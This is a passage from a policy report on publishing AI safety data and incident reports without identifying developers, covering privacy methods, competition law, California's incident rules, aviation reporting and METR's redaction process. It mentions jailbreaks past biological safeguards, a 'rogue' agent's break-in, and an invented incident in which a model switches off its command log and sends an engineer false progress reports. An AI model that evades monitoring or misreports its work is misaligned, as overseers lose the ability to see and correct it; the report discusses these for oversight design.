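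Incident counts pose a further problem because they have no natural maximum, so the intermediary would have to set one. If it counted no more than 50 incidents from any developer, one company could move the total by 50, and at an ε of 1 the noise would have a scale of 50 on a true total of 60. Publishing repeatedly requires more noise each time, because the values of ε add up across releases. To stay within a total of 1 for the year, an intermediary that published the mean score every quarter could use an ε of only 0.25 each time, and the noise would have a scale of 100 points.

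Differential privacy is much better suited to protecting the users of a single developer. A company with a million users could report the share who had received dangerous advice, and the noise needed to protect each user would barely change that figure, so it would not hide the company's own result.

### Charts with unnamed models

An intermediary can also show each result separately and leave out the names. The UK AI Security Institute did this in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarised two years of tests on more than 30 advanced AI systems. In the appendix, the institute describes the results as aggregated and says it does not label specific models or companies.

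The institute usually gave each model ten attempts at a task, calculated the success rate and averaged it across tasks. It did not average across companies, so a point on one of its charts generally shows a single model's performance. The minimum-contributor and p-percent rules would have blocked such points, because each has only one contributor.

A reader with a list of launch dates could probably also identify some of the unnamed models in the charts. The horizontal axis shows each model's release date, which is public. Several charts, including AISI's chart of software tasks, use different markers for older kinds of model and for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Many charts track the best result so far, which rules out weaker models released at about the same time.

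The matching would be imprecise. The axes are marked only in years, so a reader might misjudge a date by several weeks, and developers sometimes release competing models within days of each other. The institute also tested later versions of some models but plotted them at their original release dates. It could have given much more protection by grouping results into half-years and giving the highest and lowest score for each, though this would have made it harder for readers to see how quickly models were improving.

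Readers lose the most from anonymity in the chapter on safeguards. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. Its testers needed 10 minutes to find a way past the biological safeguards of one and more than seven hours for the other, which AISI calls Model B. It also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some very recent systems. A hospital or school choosing between products would want to know which systems these were. The institute's stated purpose was to show trends and not to compare companies, and the report serves that purpose well, but customers can't use these findings to choose a product.

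By May 2026 UK AISI was publishing some results for named models. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cybersecurity tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. It also names Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as the models that broke the earlier trend. In another post, UK AISI compared the cyber skills of an open-weight model with those of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

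Publishing results with model names can reveal which models appeared in an earlier anonymous chart. The December chart of cyber tasks shows the length of task that each model completes half the time, while the May estimates use a success rate of 80%, so a reader can't match the numbers directly. But models that do well on one measure will usually do well on the other, so their order alone may identify several of them. Before an intermediary names a model, it should compare the new figures with every anonymous chart it has published from the same test.

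### What competition law allows

Confidentiality rules protect developers from each other, but even if every developer agrees to share information, competition law can forbid the exchange to protect their customers. The Department of Justice gives the reasoning in its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on the Agri Stats settlement. If companies can see one another's prices and output, each knows that rivals will notice and match a price cut, so it has less reason to make one. Companies that have secretly agreed to keep prices high can use the same information to catch anyone who breaks the agreement. The risk is greater when the information is detailed, recent and reliable, and when customers can't see it. Averages and anonymous figures reduce the risk but don't always remove it.

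The government's economic expert estimated that, allowing for other influences, pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6% after processors stopped taking part in Agri Stats. Those estimates were never tested at trial, but they suggest that reports without company names can still affect a market.

For many years American companies had numerical limits to follow. In 1996 the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission described a "safety zone" for surveys of health-care prices and of the pay of health-care staff. They would not challenge a survey, except in extraordinary circumstances, if it met these conditions:

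- A third party, such as a trade association or a university, ran the survey.
- The data was more than three months old.
- Each published statistic came from at least five providers, and none of them accounted for more than 25% of it.
- Nobody who received the results could work out what a particular provider charged or paid.

A survey outside the zone could still be legal, and the agencies would weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. Although the policy covered only health care, lawyers in other industries widely treated its numbers as a guide. The Justice Department withdrew the policy in February 2023, calling it too permissive about information sharing, and the Federal Trade Commission did the same that July. Companies can still ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, but meeting a set of numbers no longer guarantees safety.

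The Agri Stats settlement sets the most prominent new thresholds for combined figures. The parties filed their proposed judgment in May 2026, and a federal court in Minnesota gave the settlement final approval in September (Clough, 2026, *DOJ Gets Final OK For Agri Stats Antitrust Settlement*). Under the terms filed in May, each combined figure must come from at least three processors, none of which may supply more than 70% of the data. This limit applies only to reports that cover at least half of US sales in the relevant part of the meat market. The rule for averages for a quarter of the field is weaker, because they need data from three production complexes and the clause doesn't require those to belong to different companies.

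Data must be at least 45 days old on average, or 90 days old if it reflects a decision about future production, such as how many breeding chicks to raise. Agri Stats may not list or rank the participants, although it may tell a processor which quartile it falls into. It must also offer most of its reports for sale to anyone in the United States, so that supermarkets can see these reports too.

The settlement's rules on prices are stricter. It bans the sales reports that processors had used to find products they could charge more for. A subsidiary may keep publishing its more general price reports, which customers could already buy. It may add a product category only if at least five processors make the product and none accounts for more than half of US sales. Economic Liberties, an American group that campaigns against monopolies, condemned the settlement, partly because processors can still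 learn how they compare with competitors.

These terms bind only Agri Stats. They are a compromise that ended one lawsuit, and another company that followed them exactly could still face a challenge. The table applies these terms and the older safety zone to the 60 incidents.

| Condition | 1996 safety zone | Agri Stats settlement | The four invented developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | At least five | At least three | Four: outside the safety zone, within the settlement |
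| Largest share | 25% | 70% | 67%: outside the safety zone, within the settlement |
| Age | More than three months | 45 days on average; 90 for production decisions | A total for 2026 could appear in April 2027 under the safety zone, or in February under the settlement |
| Identity | No provider's prices or pay can be worked out | No participant lists or rankings | Birch can estimate Alder's figure to within 20%, even without a list or a ranking |

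The Agri Stats limits would allow a published total that reveals one company's figure almost exactly. If three developers had 70, 29 and 1 incidents, the largest would have exactly 70% of the total. The second could subtract its own 29 from the published total of 100 and estimate the largest developer's count at 71, an error of about 1%.

The safety zone gave far more protection. If no company has more than 25% of a total, the two largest have at most half of it, so the other contributors together have at least twice as much as the largest company. If the second-largest company subtracted its own figure from the total, the result would be at least three times the largest company's true figure. But even if the minimum number of contributors had been four, four developers could have met the 25% limit only if they had all reported exactly the same number.

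### How far these limits fit safety data

These limits were developed for prices, wages and output, and it is uncertain how far courts would apply them to incident counts or test scores. A count of break-ins by AI models would not help a rival set its prices, but other safety data is closer to what competition law covers. A score on an unreleased model reveals the quality of a future product. The amount of computing power set aside for the next training run is similar to the number of breeding chicks, because both show how much a company plans to produce. An intermediary should leave prices, launch dates and computing plans out of the data it sends back to developers, even in combined form.

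Developers might also compete less on safety. If a quarterly average showed that rivals spent very little time on testing, a developer that had been spending more might cut back. But customers and legislators would see the same average and might press all the companies to do better, which is a good reason to publish results to everyone at once. A private report showing each developer where it stood would let the companies compare themselves without informing the public, much as the old Agri Stats reports did.

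An intermediary can't remove the legal risk by being trustworthy. The Department of Justice treats reliable figures as a danger because competitors can coordinate more easily when a third party has audited them, even though audited figures are the ones the public most needs.

A lawsuit filed in September 2026 shows how a safety measure can lead to a competition case. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, subscribers to the four companies' chatbots allege that the companies' leaders illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for the slowdown in an essay that month, and the plaintiffs say the other three leaders confirmed their agreement the same day. Amodei had also asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Fortune's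 *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress or a government agency for regulation.

The suit concerns an alleged agreement, not the publication of data, but the two could become connected because any agreement to slow down would need someone to check that all the companies were complying. Suppose an intermediary published the average amount of computing power that four developers used each quarter. People worried about AI risk would call this verification, but a court that considered the agreement illegal might see it as the companies' way of detecting violations.

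An intermediary can lower the risk by dealing with each developer separately, so that developers make their decisions independently, and by deciding for itself what to collect and publish. Figures that a government requires are probably safer than figures that companies agree to exchange. In 1996 the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission accepted that public surveys might raise no concerns if the competing providers had not started them. California's yearly incident report has the advantage of a government requirement, since developers must supply the information whether or not their rivals do.

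### Choosing what to publish

Publishing the total for the four invented developers is unsafe unless Alder can tolerate others estimating its count to within 20%. The total is also not very informative. It gives an average of 15 incidents per company, but three had fewer and Alder had far more, so a reader might conclude that the whole industry has a moderate problem when one company has a large one.

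The intermediary could ask each developer for permission to publish its number by name. Statistics offices sometimes ask a dominant company for such a waiver, because its consent can let them publish a figure that they would otherwise have to withhold. An incident count is unlikely to be a trade secret, so this would often be the best solution. The developers could agree to it before they report anything.

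Alder might reasonably object that a high incident count can reflect honest reporting, better monitoring or more customers. A rate, such as incidents per million users, would be fairer, but the number of users may be confidential. The intermediary could check that number privately and place each company's rate in a broad band, such as "fewer than one incident per million users". Some developers would still prefer to report less if they were named, and where reporting is voluntary, the intermediary may have to keep them anonymous to get the data.

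If Alder refuses, or if the law requires the intermediary to combine the figures, a range is the safest option. METR avoids comparing companies altogether, but an intermediary can warn readers that the figures are uneven without saying who had the most. It might write:

> Four developers reported between 50 and 99 critical safety incidents in 2026. The numbers varied widely, so an average would be misleading. We chose the ranges before we collected the data, and we will not revise this figure if a developer later withdraws.

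A range this wide could hide a rise from 60 incidents to 95 the following year. The intermediary can partly make up for this by describing the kinds of incident and what would have prevented them, which engineers and legislators may find more useful than the count.

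## Publishing incident data without identifying the source

Engineers can learn from a description of another developer's incident how to prevent the next one, but a description is easier to trace to its source than a count of incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services will face this problem in its first yearly report on critical safety incidents, due on 1 January 2027. The law requires it to keep the developers anonymous.

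### California's reporting rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident
- death or injury that results from someone stealing, altering or gaining unauthorised access to a model's weights
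- death or injury that results from loss of control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. It can choose to amend its report when it learns more. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office has to review only the developers' reports.

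The list omits a great deal. A developer wouldn't have to report the theft of a copy of its best model if nobody was harmed. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said even the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold.

The threshold may soon change. In August, OpenAI called for amendments to the law (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend the duty to loss-of-control incidents like the recent hacks (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, he released recommendations to report more kinds of incident and to cut the deadline for critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI,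 Anthropic releases*, 2026). These proposals have no force until legislators adopt them (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

A broader duty would make anonymity easier and give the public more information. If the office reviews only one incident in a year, it can't combine that incident with others to hide the source. Under the present threshold, the worst incidents would also be the hardest to disguise, because an event that killed 50 people would be widely reported. Anonymity is most useful for incidents in which a model deceives its developer, since these can happen entirely inside the company.

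### What the yearly report can contain

Each report covers the incidents that the office has reviewed since the last one. It must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or that another law prohibits the office from disclosing. Embarrassment to a developer is not a reason to omit a fact, so the office can publish one that is otherwise harmless as long as readers can't tell which developer it concerns.

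The law exempts developers' original reports from public-records requests, so the public can't get them. The California Legislature explained that the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold details of an unfixed weakness, but a less convincing one after the developer has fixed the weakness. The exemption has no end date, so the yearly summary may be the only official account of an incident that the public ever sees.

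Legislators left the method to the office. They didn't define "anonymized" or "aggregated", set a minimum number of developers for each figure, or say whether the report may describe individual incidents. They also didn't say how to count an event that both a developer and a member of the public report. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the sorting of incident information as one of the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

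By August 2026, the office had revealed little about its approach. Its portal page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, described what developers should submit but not how the office would anonymise it. The state's list of required reports, State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed the January deadline but no filing. Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* did not include an AI incident report either. An early report was unlikely, but the office could have published its method at any time, so that developers would know what to expect before they wrote their reports.

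The office may not hear about some incidents because it can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of California's, even if that rule doesn't require developers to report to California. The yearly total could therefore fall because developers had started reporting to the federal government instead. The office should say which developers' reports it no longer receives, or at least how many developers have switched.

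### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law. Its incident reports contain the same four items, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. The state has set up an office called DIGIT to administer the law.

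The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which include serious harm to people, property or the environment and major disruption of critical infrastructure. It separately requires incident reporting for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for those systems.

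| | California | New York | EU, most capable general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice, depending on the harm |
| Collector | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, part of the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
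| Enforcer | Attorney General | DIGIT oversees enforcement | The Commission, which has been able to fine these developers since 2 August 2026 |
| Regular public account of incidents | Yearly anonymised report | Yearly summary | None required by the Act |

WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* adds that New York's yearly report will contain observations about the safety of frontier models and suggested changes to the law. These observations and suggestions could be more useful than a table of incidents, because an office can draw a general lesson from a confidential file without describing the event behind it.

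A short reporting deadline gets a warning to the authorities sooner but gives the developer less time to find the cause. Under the EU's code of practice, developers follow their first report with updates and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. California and New York should ask for something similar. If they publish only what developers knew in the first few days, their summaries will contain little about causes, and some of that will be wrong.

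The AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information and to request only the data they strictly need. It has no equivalent of California's yearly report, so Europeans may learn less about incidents even though the Act covers more of them.

Readers can identify a developer by combining two summaries, even when each was written carefully. Suppose California describes an incident as "internal use, first half of 2027", and New York describes the same incident as "a coding agent, second quarter". A reader who matches them knows the quarter, the type of system and the setting. California's Attorney General must also publish a yearly anonymised report on whistleblower disclosures, and those disclosures may concern the same event. The offices should agree on common categories and periods, and compare drafts before any of them publishes.

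### How NASA separates reporting from punishment

Aviation has much more experience with confidential reports. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its way to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

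The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA has no power to punish a pilot. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works roughly as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA a report. The person's name and contact details are on a separate strip.
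2. Experienced analysts read the report. If it describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts those who can deal with it without naming the reporter.
3. An analyst may phone the reporter to clear up details.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter as proof of filing. From then on, nobody at NASA can look up who sent the report.
5. Analysts remove the remaining clues. A date becomes a month, a time becomes a six-hour period, and an airline becomes "air carrier". The code "ZZZ" often replaces the airport. The type of aircraft usually stays, because other pilots need it to understand what went wrong.
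6. NASA adds a selection of reports to a public database and discusses some of them in a monthly bulletin.

Filing one of these reports gives a pilot some protection from punishment. FAA rules forbid the agency to use the reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it normally waives the fine or suspension for a pilot who filed a report within ten days, provided that the violation was inadvertent and the pilot has a clean record for the previous five years.

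The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million in total. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

Despite their volume, the reports aren't a representative sample. People choose whether to file, and the waiver gives pilots a particular reason to report mistakes that a controller has probably noticed. NASA generally doesn't verify the accounts, and it warns users that its counts show only the minimum number of events. A rise in reports about a runway may mean that the runway has become more dangerous or that pilots there have started talking about the reporting system. Once the strip has been returned, an investigator who thinks of a new question a year later can't ask the person who filed the report.

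### Applying the aviation model to AI

An AI incident office could be separate from the regulator, as NASA is, but it would have more trouble keeping its sources anonymous. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands, while there are only a handful of AI developers.

California has partly separated collecting incident reports from enforcing the law. According to the California Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have had the Attorney General collect the reports and publish the summary. The final law gives both jobs to the Office of Emergency Services, while only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. But the office may pass reports to other state agencies, and the law doesn't stop the Attorney General from using them against the developer that filed them.

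In November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law over the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed in July. Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that Bonta also accused the company of failing to give details of dozens of other incidents. A company lawyer could conclude that disclosing an incident makes a lawsuit more likely, or that withholding details makes a lawsuit worse. Either way, the lawyer will probably want to write the report personally and keep it as short as the law allows.

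Full immunity would be too broad. The FAA's waiver covers inadvertent mistakes by individuals and excludes accidents, whereas a developer may have harmed another company or saved money by neglecting its safeguards. Filing a report shouldn't free it from liability. A narrower protection would encourage candour without giving the developer much else. The state couldn't use the report itself as evidence about the underlying incident, but it could still use logs, witnesses and anything else it obtains independently. The protection would need an exception so that the state could use a report to prove that the developer had filed late or lied.

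The EU's Regulation 376/2014, which has applied to civil aviation since November 2015, shows that a reporting duty can include protections for the people involved. Pilots and other staff must report listed types of occurrence within 72 hours, and their employer then has another 72 hours to inform the national authority. The authority may not record personal details in its database. Countries generally may not punish inadvertent violations that they discover only through these reports, but this protection excludes wilful misconduct and severe negligence, and it doesn't override national criminal law.

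Compulsory reporting makes the data depend less on who chooses to report, although people still have to notice a mistake and admit it. The regulation also requires organisations to follow up. If they identify a safety risk, they must send the authority preliminary results within 30 days and should normally send final results within three months. Countries publish safety reviews at least once a year.

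The regulation also defines anonymisation well, to include removing any detail, such as the organisation's name, from which someone could infer who the reporter or another person was. California's office could adopt the same test for developers. It would then have to check whether readers could identify the developer from a description, as well as whether the description named it.

MITRE's exchange for AI incidents depends on reciprocity instead of a legal duty. MITRE launched it in October 2024 with more than 15 organisations, including Microsoft, Intel and JPMorgan Chase. An organisation that submits an incident can be considered for membership, which gives it access to other members' incident reports. MITRE can't fine anyone, so like NASA it poses no threat to those who report, but it also can't offer them anything like the FAA's waiver.

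There is little public evidence of how much organisations use the exchange. Its list of well-known partners shows interest, but doesn't show whether they have reported their own failures. MITRE could show how much the exchange is used by publishing the number of submissions each year, which wouldn't identify anybody if the number was reasonably large. The exchange also shares its incident accounts with members, so outsiders may not learn much from it even if members do.

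### Why stories identify their source

A written account of an incident contains clues that its author may not notice, and each one rules out some developers. "A model with downloadable weights" excludes companies that keep their weights private, and "during an overnight test in Europe" excludes those with no staff there. Either phrase might be safe to publish alone, but together they could identify the developer.

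Vocabulary can also reveal a company. A report that mentions the Responsible Scaling Officer almost certainly comes from Anthropic, even if it refers to the company only as "the developer". Internal names for tools, severity levels and teams cause the same problem. The intermediary should therefore rewrite the report in its own words instead of just deleting names.

Categories are safer than free-text descriptions because every developer's incidents are described with the same few labels. An intermediary might record where the model was working, what it did, how staff found out and what allowed it to happen. An entry such as "internal use; interfered with monitoring; staff noticed; excessive permissions" gives readers useful information without any unusual wording that could identify the developer.

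Broad categories can hide what other developers need to learn from an incident. "Human error" could describe a tired engineer who clicked the wrong button or a company that gave one engineer sole charge of 5,000 agents, and these problems need different remedies. The intermediary should keep as much detail as it can about the cause and make the date, place and product less specific first, because those details do more to identify the developer than to help prevent a repeat.

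### Working through one incident

Suppose that Cedar, one of the four invented developers from the earlier example, sends California this report:

> At 02:40 on 9 March 2027, an unreleased version of Juniper 4 turned off its command log while rewriting our billing software in Oakland. It sent the on-call engineer false progress reports for six hours. We found out when a colleague noticed our cloud bill was $41,000 above forecast. The model had permission to change the log's settings.

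The office starts by removing the location and the names of the company and model. It then replaces the date with a broader period. "March 2027" would be too narrow, because Cedar's rivals may know which developers were testing a new model that month. "January to June" would be better, but the office should check how many incidents fall in that period before choosing it.

Next, the office assigns categories. It first tries "switched off a log", but Cedar was the only developer to report this. The broader category "interfered with monitoring" covers six incidents at three developers over the year, which meets the office's minimum of three contributors. Splitting the year in half would leave too few developers in each half, so the office publishes one yearly figure. It also checks that no developer reported most of the six incidents.

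| Detail in Cedar's report | Published form | What other engineers lose |
|---|---|---|
| 02:40 on 9 March 2027 | 2027 | That the incident happened at night, when few staff were watching |
| An unreleased version of Juniper 4 | A model in internal use | Whether newer models are more likely to do this |
| Rewriting billing software in Oakland | Omitted | Very little |
| Switched off its log and sent false progress reports | Interfered with monitoring | How the model deceived the engineer |
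| A cloud bill $41,000 above forecast | Staff noticed | A cheap way to catch the problem |
| Permission to change the log's settings | Permission to change the system that recorded its actions | Almost nothing |

The office then tries to identify Cedar from its own draft. It gives the job to someone who hasn't read the original report, since someone who knows the source can't easily judge how hard it is to guess. The searcher looks through news stories, company blogs, conference talks, court papers and social media, and finds an April podcast in which a Cedar engineer joked about an AI agent that had cost the company $40,000 overnight. The draft mentions "an unexpectedly high bill", which would lead a careful reader to Cedar, so the office removes the phrase.

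AI search tools make this check easy, but they also help anyone who wants to identify the developer. The office should give the tool only the text it plans to publish, not the confidential report, because the company that runs the tool may be one of Cedar's rivals. It should repeat the search shortly before publication in case new stories have appeared.

The office also leaves out the number of developers, since Elm, which reported no such incidents, would otherwise learn that all its rivals did. Suppose that a second incident among the six had the same cause as Cedar's. The published paragraph might read:

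> Developers reported six incidents in 2027 in which a model in internal use interfered with the systems monitoring it. In some of these, the model had permission to change the system that recorded its actions. We recommend that developers remove such permissions and keep a second record that the model cannot reach.

This keeps the most important lesson but omits the useful fact that an unexpected bill exposed the model. The office could cover that a few months later in general guidance advising developers to set spending alerts for their agents. It could illustrate the advice with a public case, such as the theft that led METR to add spending alerts, without mentioning Cedar's incident. This works whenever readers can understand the lesson without knowing about the incident.

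If other companies' systems have the same weakness, the office could, with Cedar's consent, privately give those companies the full technical account, but it shouldn't promise Cedar that it will stay anonymous to them.

### When the incident is already famous

None of this can disguise an event like the Hugging Face break-in. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* notes that OpenAI disclosed the incident and that Hugging Face's chief executive discussed it on national television. If an office wrote that "a model escaped from a test and attacked a platform that hosts AI models", leaving out the name would protect nobody. A description vague enough to fit several companies would contain less than readers already knew.

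An anonymous account may even do more harm than one that names the company. Suppose newspapers had reported Cedar's incident in June without mentioning that the model had deceived the engineer for six hours. An office that believes its account is anonymous might include that detail. Readers would match the account to Cedar and learn something the company had disclosed in confidence.

Publicity about some incidents also weakens the protection for others. If a category contains incidents at three developers and two are in the news, the remaining developer is effectively alone in it. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents, so an office can't assume only the most dramatic ones are public. It should remove publicly known incidents before it applies its minimum count, just as it would subtract published scores from an average.

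An intermediary can't make a famous event anonymous, and it should admit this. The best solution is to ask the developer for permission to publish a named account, including any unpublished details that would help others. The developer may welcome the chance to correct mistakes in press coverage. If it refuses, the intermediary can still direct readers to public sources, such as the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, without adding anything from its confidential files.

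Even a reference to public sources can reveal something if it confirms that the developer filed a report. The intermediary can avoid this by listing well-known events from the news whether or not it received reports about them. California's office, for example, could put such a list in an appendix:

> We compiled this list entirely from public sources. An event's presence or absence does not indicate whether anyone reported it to us or whether it met the legal definition of a critical safety incident. The list does not add to the totals in this report.

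This would be particularly useful in the first report. If the total were zero, readers might otherwise think that 2026 had been a quiet year, when its best-known incident had fallen below the reporting threshold.

A lawsuit, a former employee or the developer itself may reveal the developer's name years after the intermediary has described an incident anonymously, and the intermediary can't recall a report that people have already downloaded. Before publishing, it should therefore read each description as though it named the developer. It should remove any detail that would then expose a trade secret or help an attacker, even if readers are unlikely to guess the name today.

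## Reviewing and redacting a report before release

Intermediaries usually publish combined figures and anonymous incidents in a longer report that also names companies and draws conclusions about them. Before release, the intermediary has to let each developer correct mistakes and protect its secrets, but not rewrite the findings. METR did this with four developers at once for its Frontier Risk Report, and described the process and the compromises it made.

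### How METR released the Frontier Risk Report

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, and it published the results in May. The public report is more than 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements.

METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company then approved the non-public information about itself that METR could disclose, and could redact or anonymise the rest. METR then wrote the public report, which no company had a right to approve. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent all four a draft, explaining that it was giving notice and not asking for permission. It made minor corrections and added some information in response to their comments.

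Clearing the facts before writing the public report makes it harder for a company to block an unwelcome argument by withholding evidence, because the company doesn't yet know exactly how METR will use each number. But the company also can't judge how its facts will look beside those of its rivals, and METR could have found while writing that it needed something nobody had cleared. The courtesy draft gave both sides a chance to catch such problems. A draft like this also lets each company see the information about the others a week early, so the intermediary should finish all anonymising before sending it.

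Until a company approved the first piece of non-public information, it could leave the pilot without any public notice. The private reports came before this point, so a company could read METR's findings and then leave, and readers can't tell whether another company did.

### How the need for good relations affected the report

METR needed good relations with companies, so it offered the silent exit and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. Its executive summary gives no examples of the redactions it resisted. Companies removed some interesting supporting details, and METR mentioned a removal only when it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it called subjective.

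It makes sense for METR to set a high bar for contesting any single redaction, because a quarrel over a colourful example could use up goodwill it needs for something more important. But if companies remove 50 such details from a report, each unimportant by itself, readers may be left with a series of bare assertions. To prevent this, an intermediary could review all the minor redactions together before publication and contest the few where restoring the detail would help readers most.

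METR also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. Careful editors cut such claims, so the omission does no harm if METR held flattering claims to the same standard. If it kept equally weak praise, the report would make the companies look slightly better than the evidence justified. An intermediary can check for this bias by listing the claims it cut for lack of evidence and counting how many were favorable to the company.

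METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. Comparisons can mislead when companies answer the same question in different ways, and a company that expects a bad ranking may decline to take part. But without them, a reader can't easily see that one company has fallen behind the others. Comparing each company with its own published promises may be less contentious, and it still shows readers which companies are falling short of those promises.

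A reader commented under METR's post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was a fair description in May, when the companies could withdraw with few consequences. Anthropic and OpenAI have since publicly promised access, which would make withdrawing awkward. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, and it could probably contest more redactions the second time. METR stood by its conclusions but said future assessments should have clearer standards for what assessors and the public get to see.

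### A timetable for release

The timetable below keeps METR's private reports and courtesy draft and adds deadlines and a test of the finished text. It would suit a report of ordinary length covering several developers.

| Working day | Step | If it runs late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Each developer gets a private report on itself, in which the intermediary has marked the passages it plans to publish | All later dates move |
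| 10 | The developer sends factual corrections and redaction requests | The intermediary goes ahead without them |
| 13 | The intermediary sends its decisions and replacement wording | Publication waits |
| 18 | A referee rules on anything still in dispute | The detail stays out and the report notes the disagreement |
| 21 | People outside the project finish trying to identify sources and recover removed facts | Publication waits |
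| 22 | All the developers get a courtesy copy | Publication waits |
| 27 | The intermediary checks the final files, signs off and publishes | The developers hear the new date |

Marking the passages intended for publication saves the developer from arguing over material that nobody outside the company will see. It also lets the evaluators put more detail in the private report, where the developer can use it to fix problems.

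### Corrections and redaction requests

The developer should send its corrections separately from its redaction requests. If one approval covers both, as in OpenAI's published terms, a developer can delay a report by disputing a fact unrelated to its secrets.

A correction should concern something that can be checked against records. When METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that Anthropic's summary of a survey about people's use of a model had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anyone with the responses can check that. METR also objected that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample. That objection is a judgement, which records can't settle. A developer checking an evaluator's report should be able to have a miscount corrected, but it should publish a reply if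 it merely disagrees with a judgement.

A redaction request should quote the exact words to be removed, and give the permitted ground, the harm that release would cause and a suggested replacement. If a developer only asks the intermediary to remove page 12, the intermediary has to guess which fact is the problem and will probably remove too much. Requests should also be in writing, because a company may ask for things in a phone call that it wouldn't want to justify on paper.

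When a developer requests a redaction, the intermediary first checks that the stated ground applies and that the information isn't already public. It then looks for the smallest redaction that would prevent the harm. The decision should be made by someone who doesn't manage the relationship with the developer, because the person who does will have to ask the developer for access again and so has the strongest reason to give way.

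When the intermediary removes a detail, it should try to replace it with wording that preserves what the detail showed. "A senior manager" can replace a name, and "within a few days" can replace a date. From a black bar, readers learn only that something is missing, though its width may help them guess a short name. If no replacement is safe, the intermediary can still describe the kind of material it removed. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, its staff member Lucas Sato told a reader on the forum LessWrong that the redactions covered details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. Sato added that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions.

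Redactions must not remove the basic context that the Canadian AI Safety Institute wants evaluators to state. For example, if a redaction hid that a test covered only coding agents inside the company, readers might apply the result to the company's public chatbot. The intermediary should refuse any redaction that would mislead readers this way, or leave out the result too.

### Trying to identify the sources

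Before release, people outside the project should try to work out which developer each anonymous finding concerns and what the removed details were. They can work at the same organisation. METR, for example, limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, so many of its staff know little more about a project than an informed reader would.

One tester should try to identify companies using only the draft and public information. Another should try as a rival developer would, by ruling out their own company and subtracting its figures from any totals. A researcher who worked on only one company's assessment can take this second role without being given any new confidential information.

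The intermediary numbers each anonymous finding and gives the testers a day or two. For each finding, the testers name the most likely company, say how confident they are and mark the words that led them to that answer. With four companies and twelve findings, a tester guessing at random would get three right on average and would get seven or more right only about once in 70 tries, so a score that high means the draft reveals too much.

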